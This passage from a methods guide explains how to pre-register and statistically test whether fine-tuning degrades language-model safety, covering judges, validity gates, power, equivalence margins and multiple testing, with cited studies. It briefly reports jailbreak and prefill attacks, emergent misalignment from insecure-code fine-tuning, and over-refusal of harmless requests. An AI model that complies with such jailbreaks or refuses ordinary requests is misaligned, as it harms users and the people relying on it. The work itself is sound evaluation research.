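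The decoding settings determine how the model picks each token and when it stops. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. When Kaya sampled twice from the same unmodified weights, the judge's label differed between the two runs for 15.1% of prompts in one model and 18.9% in another. Greedy decoding removes this randomness but leaves the answers sensitive to tiny changes in the weights. With it, 8-bit copies almost identical to three original models received a different label on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, yet the overall rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 points. The outcome should therefore be a difference between two rates, because a list of prompts on which the model changed its answer is weak evidence that fine-tuning did anything.

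The maximum answer length is also a decoding setting. Kaya stopped every answer at 128 tokens, and 85% of the answers from one 4-bit model reached that limit. Many of these began with something like a refusal, started to comply, and were then cut off. Kaya's own labels differed from the judge's on 27.9% of cut-off answers, compared with 12.9% of finished ones.

The definition then names the judge and its version, reproduces its instructions in full, and states what counts as unsafe. Most importantly, it says whether partial help counts as unsafe, as Kaya decided it did. Even a scorer that only looks for an answer letter needs a full description. For example, Llama 4 tends to reason at length before it answers, and its accuracy on a set of questions about social bias rose from 76.7% to 93.0% when Gringras scored the last answer letter in its text instead of the first.

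Some answers will be empty, cut off or incoherent, and even a few of these can reverse a result. Gringras compared Gemini answering directly with Gemini inside ReAct, a program that lets the model reason and use tools in a loop. Under ReAct, the share of answers with no readable choice rose from 1.0% to 3.4%. Gemini became 1.6 points less safe under ReAct if these answers were counted as unsafe, but 0.6 points safer if they were left out. For harmful compliance, the most sensible rule is to keep such answers in the total, count them as giving no help, report their share separately, and set a maximum for that share so that a model is not rated safe because it is broken.

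Pooling is the arithmetic that turns thousands of labels into one number. Let $y_{i,s}$ be 1 if the fine-tuned model from seed $s$ gives harmful help on prompt $i$, and 0 otherwise, and let $y_{i,0}$ be the same for the original model. With $N$ prompts and $S$ seeds, a plain choice is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,s}\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{i,0}.$$

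This weights every prompt and every seed equally. A team could instead weight each type of harm equally, or use the worst seed, and either could be reasonable if the team chose it beforehand. Finally, a decision rule specifies which conclusion the team will draw from each possible value of $\Delta$ and its uncertainty.

### One outcome, several, or an average

A single primary outcome gives the clearest result, since nobody can argue afterwards about which number counted, but the headline result then leaves out everything else. If the primary outcome is harmful compliance, for example, a support model that helps with no more harmful requests than before will be reported as unchanged, even if it now refuses a third of ordinary customers.

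Co-primary outcomes are two or more outcomes that together decide the evaluation's conclusion. The team has to write down how they combine, because otherwise it can still pick its conclusion after seeing the results. It can require every outcome to be acceptable before the model passes, or it can claim safety degradation if any one outcome gets worse. Under the first rule, adding outcomes makes it harder for an unsafe model to pass, but also harder for a safe one, because the team must measure each outcome precisely. Under the second, each added outcome is another chance of a false alarm, and the team has to correct its statistical tests for that.

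A composite score averages several readouts. It is often steadier than any one of them because it draws on more data, and a team that has registered it cannot base its conclusion on only the readout that came out well. However, very different changes can produce the same average.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, scored publicly available models derived from two small base models on four axes, and averaged the axes with equal weights. A positive number means that the derived models were worse than the original chat model, in percentage points:

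| Axis | Llama-3.2-1B (8 models) | Qwen3-1.7B (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful requests | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| Help with cyberattacks | +4.8 | +2.3 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | −2.6 | +20.1 |
| Loss of knowledge and reasoning | +9.5 | +9.2 |
| Average | +4.2 | +7.7 |

Going by the average, the Qwen models deteriorated almost twice as much. But they gave no more help with ordinary harmful requests than before, and most of their loss came from refusing harmless ones. Anyone who used the average to measure danger would therefore worry about the wrong family. The average can also hide large changes within a single model. One Qwen fine-tune's average changed by only 0.9 points, even though it became 18.5 points safer on harmful requests and 8.2 points safer on cyberattacks, while its refusals of harmless requests rose by 29.7 points.

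Averaging over models also hides differences between them. The Llama mean for refusing harmless requests, −2.6, is negative because three of the eight models refused less, two of them by more than ten points. The other five refused slightly more. One of the eight is also the raw pre-trained model, not a fine-tuned version of the chat model. The contrast between the two families is therefore less certain than it appears from the two means, particularly with only four Qwen models.

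Gringras found the same problem in a pre-registered study of six models on four safety benchmarks. One comparison added a second copy of the model to criticise the first copy's answer. Across all four benchmarks, the safety score fell by 0.8 points, well inside the registered margin of 2 points, so the registered conclusion was that the critic made no practical difference. Yet the score for avoiding social bias fell by 7.6 points, and truthfulness rose by 4.1.

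Rankings also depended on the benchmark. In a smaller multiple-choice comparison of five models, GPT-5.2 came last on social bias and first on resisting sycophancy. The bias ranking rests on a small difference, since GPT-5.2 gave 108 safe answers out of 120 and the best model gave 116. When the models answered the sycophancy questions in their own words, Claude Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.2, by 75% to 60%. Gringras also estimated how well a model's average score would generalize to similar benchmarks and set-ups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.88. An interval that wide gives little reason to trust a composite score in a release decision, but it doesn't prove that composites are useless.

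For a check after fine-tuning, a single primary outcome is usually best, with over-refusal as a secondary one. Co-primary outcomes make sense if the team would withhold the model because of a bad result on either one. A composite makes sense if someone can defend its weights, for instance because the company would accept fifty needless refusals to prevent one harmful answer. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement of this kind. Han and Takahashi's average gives a point of lost exam knowledge the same weight as a point of extra help with cyberattacks, and I doubt many companies would agree to that.

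### Validity gates

A validity gate is a condition that the measurement has to meet before its result counts. The most useful one is a minimum level of agreement between the judge and people who label the same answers. Kaya registered a gate of this kind, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Kaya set the gate at 0.60:

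| Model | Agreement | Kappa | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 0.50 | missed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 0.60 | met |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% | 0.52 | missed |

Qwen3-4B had the highest raw agreement between labellers but did not pass the gate. Most of its answers were harmless, and two labellers who nearly always choose "harmless" will agree about four times in five regardless of what the answers say.

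Because of the misses, Kaya led with the human labels, which made the main result larger. Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to harmful content more often than the original, by 6.2 points according to the judge and by 19.4 points according to the human labels, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4 for the latter. Kaya labelled the answers alone, so the gate measured agreement with one reader, who may have been stricter than others would be.

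Kappa alone is not enough for a before-and-after check, because it doesn't show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts harm. Kaya's judge erred mostly by missing harm. It flagged 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as harmful, while Kaya flagged 38.3%. The comparison suffers most when the judge's errors change with fine-tuning. The team should therefore require a minimum kappa for each model and limit how much the gap between the judge's rate and the human rate may differ between the two models.

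Another gate is whether the fine-tuned model has learned its task. If it hasn't, a finding that it stayed safe is of little use, because the team will have to train it again. A further gate is whether the test can detect a change in safety, since a finding of no change means nothing otherwise. The team can check this by running the same prompts and judge on a model deliberately fine-tuned on harmful data. If that model also looks safe, the test isn't working.

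The team should check whether the gates are met before anyone computes the main comparison. Someone who already knows that the model passed will find it easy to believe that a kappa of 0.57 is close enough.

### A reading for every result

Before the runs, the team writes the sentence it will publish for each possible result, because the same numbers can support two different sentences. Gringras found that ReAct lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to −0.2. The interval excludes zero, so safety got worse, but it also lies entirely within the margin of 2 points, so the change was too small to matter. Gringras reported both conclusions. A team that has to decide on a release needs to have settled beforehand which one to put first.

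The plan should define "unchanged" more strictly than "no significant difference", because a small or noisy study will rarely find a significant difference even when safety has changed. On the judge's labels, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B in Kaya's first test differed from the original by 0.0 points, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. That interval fits within Kaya's margin of 5 points, which supports a claim of no important change. On the human labels, the difference was +0.7 points, but the result is inconclusive because the interval, from −9.1 to +10.7, extends past the margin in both directions. The plan needs a separate sentence for inconclusive results.

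Apparent improvements in safety also need checking. When the 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, Kaya checked whether it had become safer and found that it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, by 5.7 points in an exploratory comparison. A plan can specify that a model will be called "safer" only if over-refusal has not risen by more than a stated amount.

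If a gate fails, the result is "not measurable", and the plan has to state what happens then. Otherwise, a team might take the failed measurement to mean there is no objection to releasing the model, and release it.

### A complete entry

Here is how the company with the customer-support model might fill in its plan. It retrains the model regularly, so its claim is about the training recipe. All the details are invented, and the company would have to justify the margin and the number of prompts and runs separately.

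| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does fine-tuning on our support transcripts raise harmful compliance? |
| Fine-tuned model | Five LoRA runs with seeds 1 to 5, using the attached training settings; last checkpoint of each; 16-bit weights |
| Comparator | The chat model before fine-tuning (hash attached); 16-bit weights; same system prompt and chat template, with the template's date fixed |
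| Prompts and languages | The 300 harmful requests in the attached file, each in English and Spanish, none of them used in a pilot |
| Decoding | Greedy; one answer per prompt; at most 1,024 tokens |
| Judge | The attached open-weight model and instructions; labels are full help, partial help, no help and incoherent |
| Counts as unsafe | Full or partial help, with or without a warning |
| Problem answers | Empty and incoherent answers count as no help and stay in the total. The judge reads cut-off answers as they stand. If the judge returns no valid label twice, a person labels the answer |
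| Pooling | Share of unsafe answers over all 600 prompts, averaged over the five runs, minus the original model's share |
| Gates | From each side, original and fine-tuned, two people label 200 answers the judge passed and up to 100 it flagged, without knowing the model. After weighting the sample to match all answers, kappa is at least 0.60 on each side, and the gap between judge and human rates differs by at most 2 points. At most 5% of answers on each side are empty or incoherent |
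| Reading | Using a 95% interval for the change. **Unchanged**: all of it lies between −3 and +3 points. **Worse**: all of it lies above 0, and some of it at +3 or beyond. **Better**: all of it lies below 0, and some of it at −3 or beyond. **Inconclusive**: anything else. **Not measurable**: a gate fails |
| Release | Only if every gate is met and the whole interval lies below +3 points |
| Secondary outcomes | Over-refusal on the 250 safe XSTest prompts; the highest of the five runs; English and Spanish separately; a guard's unsafe rate |

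The release rule is separate from the reading because release depends only on ruling out a worsening of 3 points. An interval from −5 to +2 rules that out, even though it is inconclusive about whether the model improved.

Another company might reasonably count only full help as unsafe, or allow sampled answers because its customers will get them. The entry lets a reader see which choices were made and recompute the result, but it does not show that those choices are the best ones.

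### What else goes into the registration

The outcome definition is the core of a registration, but readers also need to know how the team arrived at it. Vaccaro designed a registration template for behavioural experiments on language models, and most of it also applies to safety evaluations after fine-tuning. Researchers give the exact prompts, model version and generation settings, including time limits and how often they will retry a failed request. If they use a provider's interface, they also give the interface version and the date of access, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without renaming it. They mark each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, name the statistical tests, and state which raw answers and code they will share. If they plan to check whether a finding holds across several models or prompts, they list them all and commit to reporting every result. Vaccaro's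 reason is that a finding that holds in all three models tested is much better evidence than one that holds in three out of six.

A fine-tuning study also has to describe the training. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions for language technology research that help with this. They cover which data the researchers will use and why, how they will split it into training and test sets, and which parameter settings they will choose. For studies in which people read a system's answers, the questions also cover how the researchers will sample the answers, whether the readers have training, and how the researchers will check the readers' reliability.

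The most unusual part of Vaccaro's template is the history of pilot runs, where researchers disclose how many versions of the prompts they tried, which models they tested, and whether any early result shaped the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is normal, but the team may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer. Readers can't take that possibility into account unless they know about the other fourteen.

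Kaya's study shows how much a pilot can overstate an effect. Kaya first ran the jailbreak test on 200 prompts, picked out what looked interesting, and then registered a test on 400 new ones. The 4-bit Llama complied 14.5 points less often than the original on the first set and 10.3 points less on the second. The 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often on the first set but only 3.8 points more on the second, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Some shrinkage is expected when a researcher picks out the largest of several noisy differences. Including the first 200 prompts in the final result would have made both effects look larger.

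The simplest safeguard is to discard the pilot data. Gringras ran about 5% of the study as a pilot to check that the software worked, and discarded those answers before the analysis. Kaya kept the 150 prompts from another pilot in the main test, but checked that the results also held on the other 412.

Some choices depend on data, so Vaccaro allows staged plans, in which researchers write the rule for the next step before they take the first. A fine-tuning team might write that it will switch to a named backup set if the original model complies with more than half of the pilot requests, since that would leave little room for the model to get worse. The template ends with a statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest team can sign this statement falsely, but doing so puts a specific false claim on record.

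### Ways to lock the plan

A plan is locked once the team can no longer change it without leaving a trace. The common methods of locking a plan differ in how fully an outsider can check for changes.

| Method | What an outsider can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The text of the plan and its date, both held by a third party | Whether the team had already done the runs, or registered other plans |
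| Published file hash | That the file released later already existed, word for word, when the hash appeared | The same, and whether the team published hashes of other plans |
| Dated commits in a private repository | The order of the changes, if the team shares the history | The same, and whether the dates are genuine |
| Peer review before the runs | That reviewers approved the plan before they saw any results | Whether the team had done runs that it did not mention |

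Public registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted are free and date each plan when the team submits it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that a team can keep its registration private until the study is finished, which should reassure anyone afraid that a rival will take the idea. But a team could also privately register two plans, one with harmful compliance as the primary outcome and the other with the guard's rate, and then make public only the one that gave the result it wanted. Registering publicly from the start makes this much harder.

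A company that can't reveal its plan yet can publish a hash of it instead. The company computes the hash of the plan file, a string of 64 characters for SHA-256, and posts it somewhere that records the date independently. The hash reveals nothing about the plan. When the company later releases the file, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the posted one. Changing even a comma in the file would change the hash, so the company must keep the original file unchanged.

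Kaya locked the plan with dated commits (saved snapshots in the version-control system Git) in a private repository. Kaya registered the study in stages from 10 to 14 November 2026, recording each test before collecting the data for it, then published the plan with a table of dates and offered the full history on request. This is better than having no record, and the paper includes details that a researcher who wanted a tidy story would have left out, such as the missed gates and a list of changes to the plan. But Git takes a commit's date from the user's computer by default, and the user can set a different date or rewrite the history, so an outsider who asks for the history still has to take Kaya's word for when each step happened.

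Kaya could have fixed this easily by publicly posting the latest Git commit's hash each time the plan grew. Each hash covers the commit's contents and all the commits before it, so outsiders could then have checked the private history.

Peer review before the runs gives the strongest assurance and takes the longest. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the plan, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, if the researchers follow the plan. Unlike the other methods, this lets reviewers catch a bad outcome definition while the team can still fix it. A reviewer might have noticed that Gringras's first sycophancy questions had nothing to do with sycophancy. In 2021 van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no journal in their field that offered registered reports. A company that wants to release a model next month can't wait for a journal, but it could ask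 an outside evaluator to review and hold its plan.

No method proves that a team registered its plan before doing any runs. Training a small model takes an afternoon, so a team could do it, look at the results and register the next morning. One partial defence is to take the training seeds from a public lottery drawn after the lock date. The registered runs then can't be older than the plan, although the team may still have tried other seeds first.

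## How many prompts, runs and tests

The support company's plan lists 300 requests, five training runs and a margin of 3 points, but it doesn't show that a study of that size could detect whether the model got worse. The team can work this out before the runs. If it waits until afterwards, it may conclude that the model didn't get worse when the study was simply too small to detect the change.

### Comparing the same prompts

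Both models answer the same prompts, so every prompt falls into one of four groups:

| | Safe after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe before** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Unsafe before** | $c$ | $d$ |

With $N$ prompts in total, the unsafe rate changes by $(b - c)/N$. Prompts that got the same label twice cancel out, and McNemar's test ignores them. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a prompt whose label changed would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a fair coin. The exact version of the test gives the probability (the p-value) that $b + c$ coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. When the counts are large, a simpler formula comes close:

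$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c},$$

where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared models' refusals with and without access to tools. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 228 requests only when it had no tools and 96 only when it had them. If each of these 324 requests had been equally likely to fall in either group, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a trillion times. But if only five prompts change, the result cannot be significant at the 0.05 level, because even if all five became unsafe, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 45 paired scenarios, therefore reports the smallest change that each comparison could reliably detect.

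An unpaired test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different prompts. This overstates the error of the difference and makes real changes harder to detect, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points out. To run a paired test, the team has to save each prompt's ID with its label. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could not run McNemar's test and called its claim of equivalence suggestive.

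The plan should also name the exact statistical procedure, because a team that registers only "a significant worsening" could choose between methods that give different answers. This happened with one eight-billion-parameter model in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), where two reasonable methods were applied. The bootstrap interval, computed from thousands of random resamples of the prompts, lay just above zero, but the exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0535, just over the usual 0.05 threshold.

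### How many prompts to use

Power is the chance that a study detects a change of a given size if the change is real. Let $p_b$ be the share of prompts that the team expects to turn from safe to unsafe, and $p_c$ the share it expects to turn the other way. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_b + p_c} + 0.84\sqrt{p_b + p_c - (p_b - p_c)^2}\right)^2}{(p_b - p_c)^2}$$

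prompts. If 8% turn unsafe and 3% turn safe, the top line is $(0.650 + 0.275)^2 = 0.856$ and the bottom line is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, which gives 343 prompts. In a study of that size, about 27 prompts would turn unsafe and 10 would turn safe, for an exact p-value of 0.008. If the unsafe rate rose from 10% to 15%, an unpaired test would need about 685 prompts for each model to detect the same change.

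The number of prompts needed depends heavily on how many labels change in either direction. When 11% of labels change and the net change is 5 points, the study needs 343 prompts. If 18% of prompts turned unsafe and 13% turned safe, the net change would still be 5 points, but the study would need 970. If 11% of labels changed but the net change were only 2.5 points, it would need almost 1,400.

A pilot on prompts excluded from the main study can estimate how often labels change. But pilots tend to overstate the size of the effect, as Kaya's did, so the team should base the sample size on the smallest worsening it would not want to miss. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) had no pilot data, so it used the smallest effect its researchers considered clinically meaningful and arrived at 197 conversations per model.

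Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, compared three defences on ten harmful prompts. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training designed to survive later tampering, then fine-tuned each version on harmful data. Afterwards one version refused five prompts and another refused two. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), and the 95% interval for the first version's 50% refusal rate ran from 24% to 76%. They used an unpaired test although the prompts were the same for both versions. A paired test could not have given a p-value below 0.25, which is the result if the better version also refused both prompts that the other refused, so that only three prompts differed. When they retrained and retested the weaker version with identical settings, it refused four prompts instead of two.

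Akram and colleagues describe the difference as an observed pattern, not a statistically resolved effect. They estimate that distinguishing 50% from 20% would take about forty prompts per version, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

Sampling several answers to each prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own solutions to maths problems. In a ten-prompt test, its refusal rate fell by 10 points. When they tested the same saved model three times on 50 prompts, with four answers to each, the rate fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points. For a version trained with a different filter on the solutions, three tests gave falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. If they had run only that test, they could have published a safety finding that the other two did not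 support.

Two hundred answers to 50 prompts carry less information than answers to 200 different prompts, because a model tends to respond similarly each time it gets the same prompt. Xu and colleagues found a standard error of 4.4 to 5.7 points for the change, whereas treating all the answers as independent gave 3.2 to 3.5. With 50 prompts, the smallest change they could detect with 80% power was about 11 points.

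### No change detected, or no important change

Xu and colleagues concluded only that any change in refusals after self-training was smaller than about eleven points. They declined to say that refusals were intact, since a change within that limit could be zero or large enough to matter in practice.

Researchers often don't distinguish between finding no significant difference and showing that two models perform about equally well. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) studied models that had been compressed to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Makers of such models often say that compression leaves quality unchanged. Of 1,398 comparisons from a public leaderboard, 26.5% showed a significant difference in accuracy, 4.9% established that the two models were within 2 points of each other, and 69% did neither. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model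 was as good as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

In very large studies, by contrast, an effect far too small to matter can be statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) used more than 11,000 paired trials, which is enough for this to happen.

A non-inferiority test deals with both problems. It assumes that the model got worse by at least the margin unless the data rule that out. The method comes from medicine, where a gentler treatment may be worth having if it is not much less effective. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The margin was 8 percentage points in the share of children who needed treatment again. The difference was 0.1 points, and its 90% interval, from −3.8 to +3.9, was entirely below the margin, so the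 trial established non-inferiority.

An equivalence test rules out a large change in either direction. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a worsening as large as the margin and the other to rule out an improvement that large. If both use the 5% level, the model passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

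Suppose harmful compliance rises by 1.2 points, with a 90% interval from −1.4 to +3.8. An ordinary test gives p = 0.45, so the team has detected no change. With a margin of 5 points, the model passes both the non-inferiority test and TOST. With a margin of 3 points, it fails both because the interval includes increases of up to 3.8 points.

If there is truly no change, a non-inferiority test at the one-sided 5% level has 80% power with about

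$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2\,(p_b + p_c)}{m^2}$$

prompts, where $m$ is the margin. If 11% of labels change, this comes to about 270 prompts for a 5-point margin, 750 for 3 points and 6,800 for 1 point. TOST has to succeed on both sides, so 1.28 replaces 0.84, and the first two numbers rise to about 380 and 1,050. Singh's sample-size tables use 0.84 for TOST too. They are right for non-inferiority, but a TOST study of that size would have only about 60% power.

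A company should base its margin on how much extra harm it could accept. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of search systems, fixed a 2-point margin before its full run, but called it a design margin, close to the smallest effect the study could detect. A safety team that chose its margin this way would be basing the amount of harm it accepts on its testing budget.

Some researchers avoid choosing a margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin that its data would pass, and argues that this removes the need for researchers to choose one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the same kind of number but warns that it only excludes larger effects and does not establish equivalence. Readers can compare a bound of 3.8 points with whatever margin they consider acceptable. But if a company deciding whether to release a model calculates that bound and then sets its margin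 at 4, it has not tested anything, because it already knew the data would pass.

### A registered equivalence claim that failed

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, registered an equivalence test for a fine-tuned Qwen model. Yuan trained the model with eight seeds on pairs of better and worse answers about company filings, and tested it on three tasks of 160 items each. The main claim was that accuracy on all three tasks would stay within 5 points of the starting model. For each task, the 90% intervals across runs and across items both had to lie within that margin, as did at least seven of the eight runs. The study measured ability, not safety, but the same rule would also work for safety.

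| Task | Change in accuracy | Interval across runs | Interval across items | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | yes |
| Writing tool commands | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | not shown |
| Sorting questions | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | no |

Yuan dropped the claim after it failed on two tasks, sorting questions and tool commands. The failure was clear on sorting questions. On tool commands, the average loss was well inside the margin, and an analysis of the runs alone would have supported equivalence. But the interval across items was too wide to support it, because the runs kept failing on the same items. Five items accounted for 28 of the 45 new errors across the eight runs. Even with consistent results from eight runs on the same 160 items, it is uncertain how the model would do on other items.

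Yuan had seen pilot results for two of the eight seeds before freezing the plan. The plan's dates come from local records that nobody else timestamped. All three verdicts stay the same when the analysis uses only the other six seeds.

### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Uncertainty about the runs can also be the larger problem. Fraser and colleagues separated several sources of this uncertainty, using five seeds for each combination of two models and two everyday instruction sets. They tested every model at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and 0.7 (sampling).

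Sampling alone made the results vary. Across five tests at temperature 0.7, a fine-tuned model's harmfulness score usually varied more than the original model's. When asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, the same Llama fine-tune rebuked the user in one answer and wrote racist text in another. Changing the seed added more variation, with results ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case.

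All four combinations became more harmful after fine-tuning, so anyone who trained a single model would have got the direction right. A single run was less reliable for smaller effects. The Llama fine-tunes were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run could have concluded the opposite.

In other studies, the seed changed whether researchers found any effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models. They fine-tuned each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and planned two seeds per model. Two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, three with only the second, and six with neither. One model had no second run. With one seed per model, they would have reported two affected models using the first seed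 or five using the second.

Counting the seeds that gave significant results exaggerates the disagreement between them, though. In all three inconsistent models, both seeds gave an effect in the same direction. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed (p = 0.051) and 2.06 points worse with the other (p < 0.001). An average over several runs, with an interval, would describe these models better than the label "consistent" or "inconsistent". The training data was insecure code, so the proportion of affected models is weak evidence about benign fine-tuning.

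For $S$ runs tested on the same $N$ prompts, the standard error of the average change follows from

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rest}}^2}{SN}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is how much the overall change varies from run to run, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is how much the change varies from prompt to prompt after averaging over runs, and $\sigma_{\text{rest}}$ covers the remaining variation. Adding prompts shrinks only the terms that contain $N$, so with a single run the error cannot fall below $\sigma_{\text{run}}$.

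Suppose that $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 3 points. This is realistic, since it would produce a typical gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest of three seeds, which is what Cao and colleagues found. Suppose also that about 11% of labels change in any one run, and that a little over half of the resulting variance is common to all runs. Then:

| Runs | Prompts | Answers from fine-tuned models | Standard error (points) |
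|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 300 | 1,500 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 |

Five runs on 300 prompts beat one run on 10,000.

The support company's plan corresponds to the row with five runs. Its 300 requests appear in both English and Spanish, but a translation is not an independent prompt, so the cautious count is 300. A standard error of 2.0 gives a 95% interval of about 4 points on either side, which is too wide to fit between −3 and +3, so the company could not have reached its "unchanged" reading. A harmless training recipe would have qualified for release only about three times in ten. For such a recipe to have an 80% chance of qualifying with the 3-point margin, the company would need about 15 runs and 1,500 requests. If it could honestly accept a 5-point margin, ten runs on the original 300 requests would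 be about enough.

These figures are slightly optimistic, because a few runs estimate the variation between runs only roughly. A 95% interval based on the runs alone extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean for five runs and 4.30 for three, instead of 1.96. The figures also leave out judge error.

If the claim is about only one set of weights, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ drops out, and McNemar's test or a paired non-inferiority test on that model is enough.

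### Many readouts, many chances of a false alarm

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40.$$

Readouts from the same answers tend to be correlated, so the figure is usually below 40%, but still well above 5%.

A single primary outcome needs no correction for multiple tests, which is one of the main reasons to use one. A rule that every readout must pass doesn't need a correction either, because a model that truly fails on one task can pass overall only if the test for that task wrongly passes it. Yuan applied no correction for this reason. The multiple-testing problem arises when a team will claim safety degradation if any one of several readouts gets worse.

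Holm's correction, one of three common remedies for multiple testing, limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

False discovery rate control, usually by the Benjamini–Hochberg method, is more lenient. It aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms to 5%. For five p-values sorted from smallest to largest, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The team finds the largest p-value within its limit and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant.

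In fixed-order testing, the team registers the order of the tests, runs each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Like Holm's correction, this limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

Here are all three applied to invented p-values for five readouts, each of which got worse:

| Readout, in registered order | p-value | No correction | Holm | False discovery rate | Fixed order |
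|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.004 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Guard's unsafe rate | 0.020 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Compliance with requests disguised as fiction | 0.300 | no | no | no | no |
| Over-refusal | 0.015 | yes | no | yes | not tested |
| Abusive replies | 0.045 | yes | no | no | not tested |

The same data give four, one, three or two significant results depending on the method, so the plan should specify which one to use. Fixed-order testing suits a team that knows which readouts matter most, but a poor choice of order can block later findings. Here, the fiction test was not significant, so a fairly clear rise in over-refusal that came after it could not be counted as significant. Holm suits a short list of claims that must each hold on their own. False discovery rate control is better for a long list, such as dozens of harm categories, where the team can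 tolerate a few false positives.

Correcting for multiple tests often changes little when effects are large. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) applied Holm's method to McNemar tests of refusals, and its main effects remained significant. Schreiber and Goldstein ran 23 tests, and controlling the false discovery rate reduced their detections from seven to six, but the same two models were still affected with both seeds.

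Correcting for multiple comparisons makes smaller real harms easier to miss. The study with 343 prompts had an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point worsening. If that readout were one of ten and the only one that had changed, Holm's method would require a p-value below 0.005, and the chance of detecting the worsening would fall to about 50%.

A team screening a model before release should leave its tests uncorrected for multiple comparisons, because a false alarm adds perhaps a day of testing, while a missed harm reaches users. The team should state how many tests it ran and treat each alarm as a reason to test again on new prompts. It can still use Holm's correction for the claims it publishes. For the release decision itself, a non-inferiority test on each readout that matters is safer than any search for significant differences, because a small or noisy study then counts against release instead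 of in favour of it.

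## A registered evaluation followed from plan to result

Nikkumbh and colleagues carried out a real evaluation that resembles the support company's imaginary one. They fine-tuned an open multilingual model on harmless instructions, registered their predictions about its safety, and tested it in several languages. The work took a month, from the first saved code on 2 November 2026 to submission on 1 December. All three of their main hypotheses passed. They also checked the guard used for those results in other ways and found that it overestimated the harm.

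### The model, the prompts and the guard

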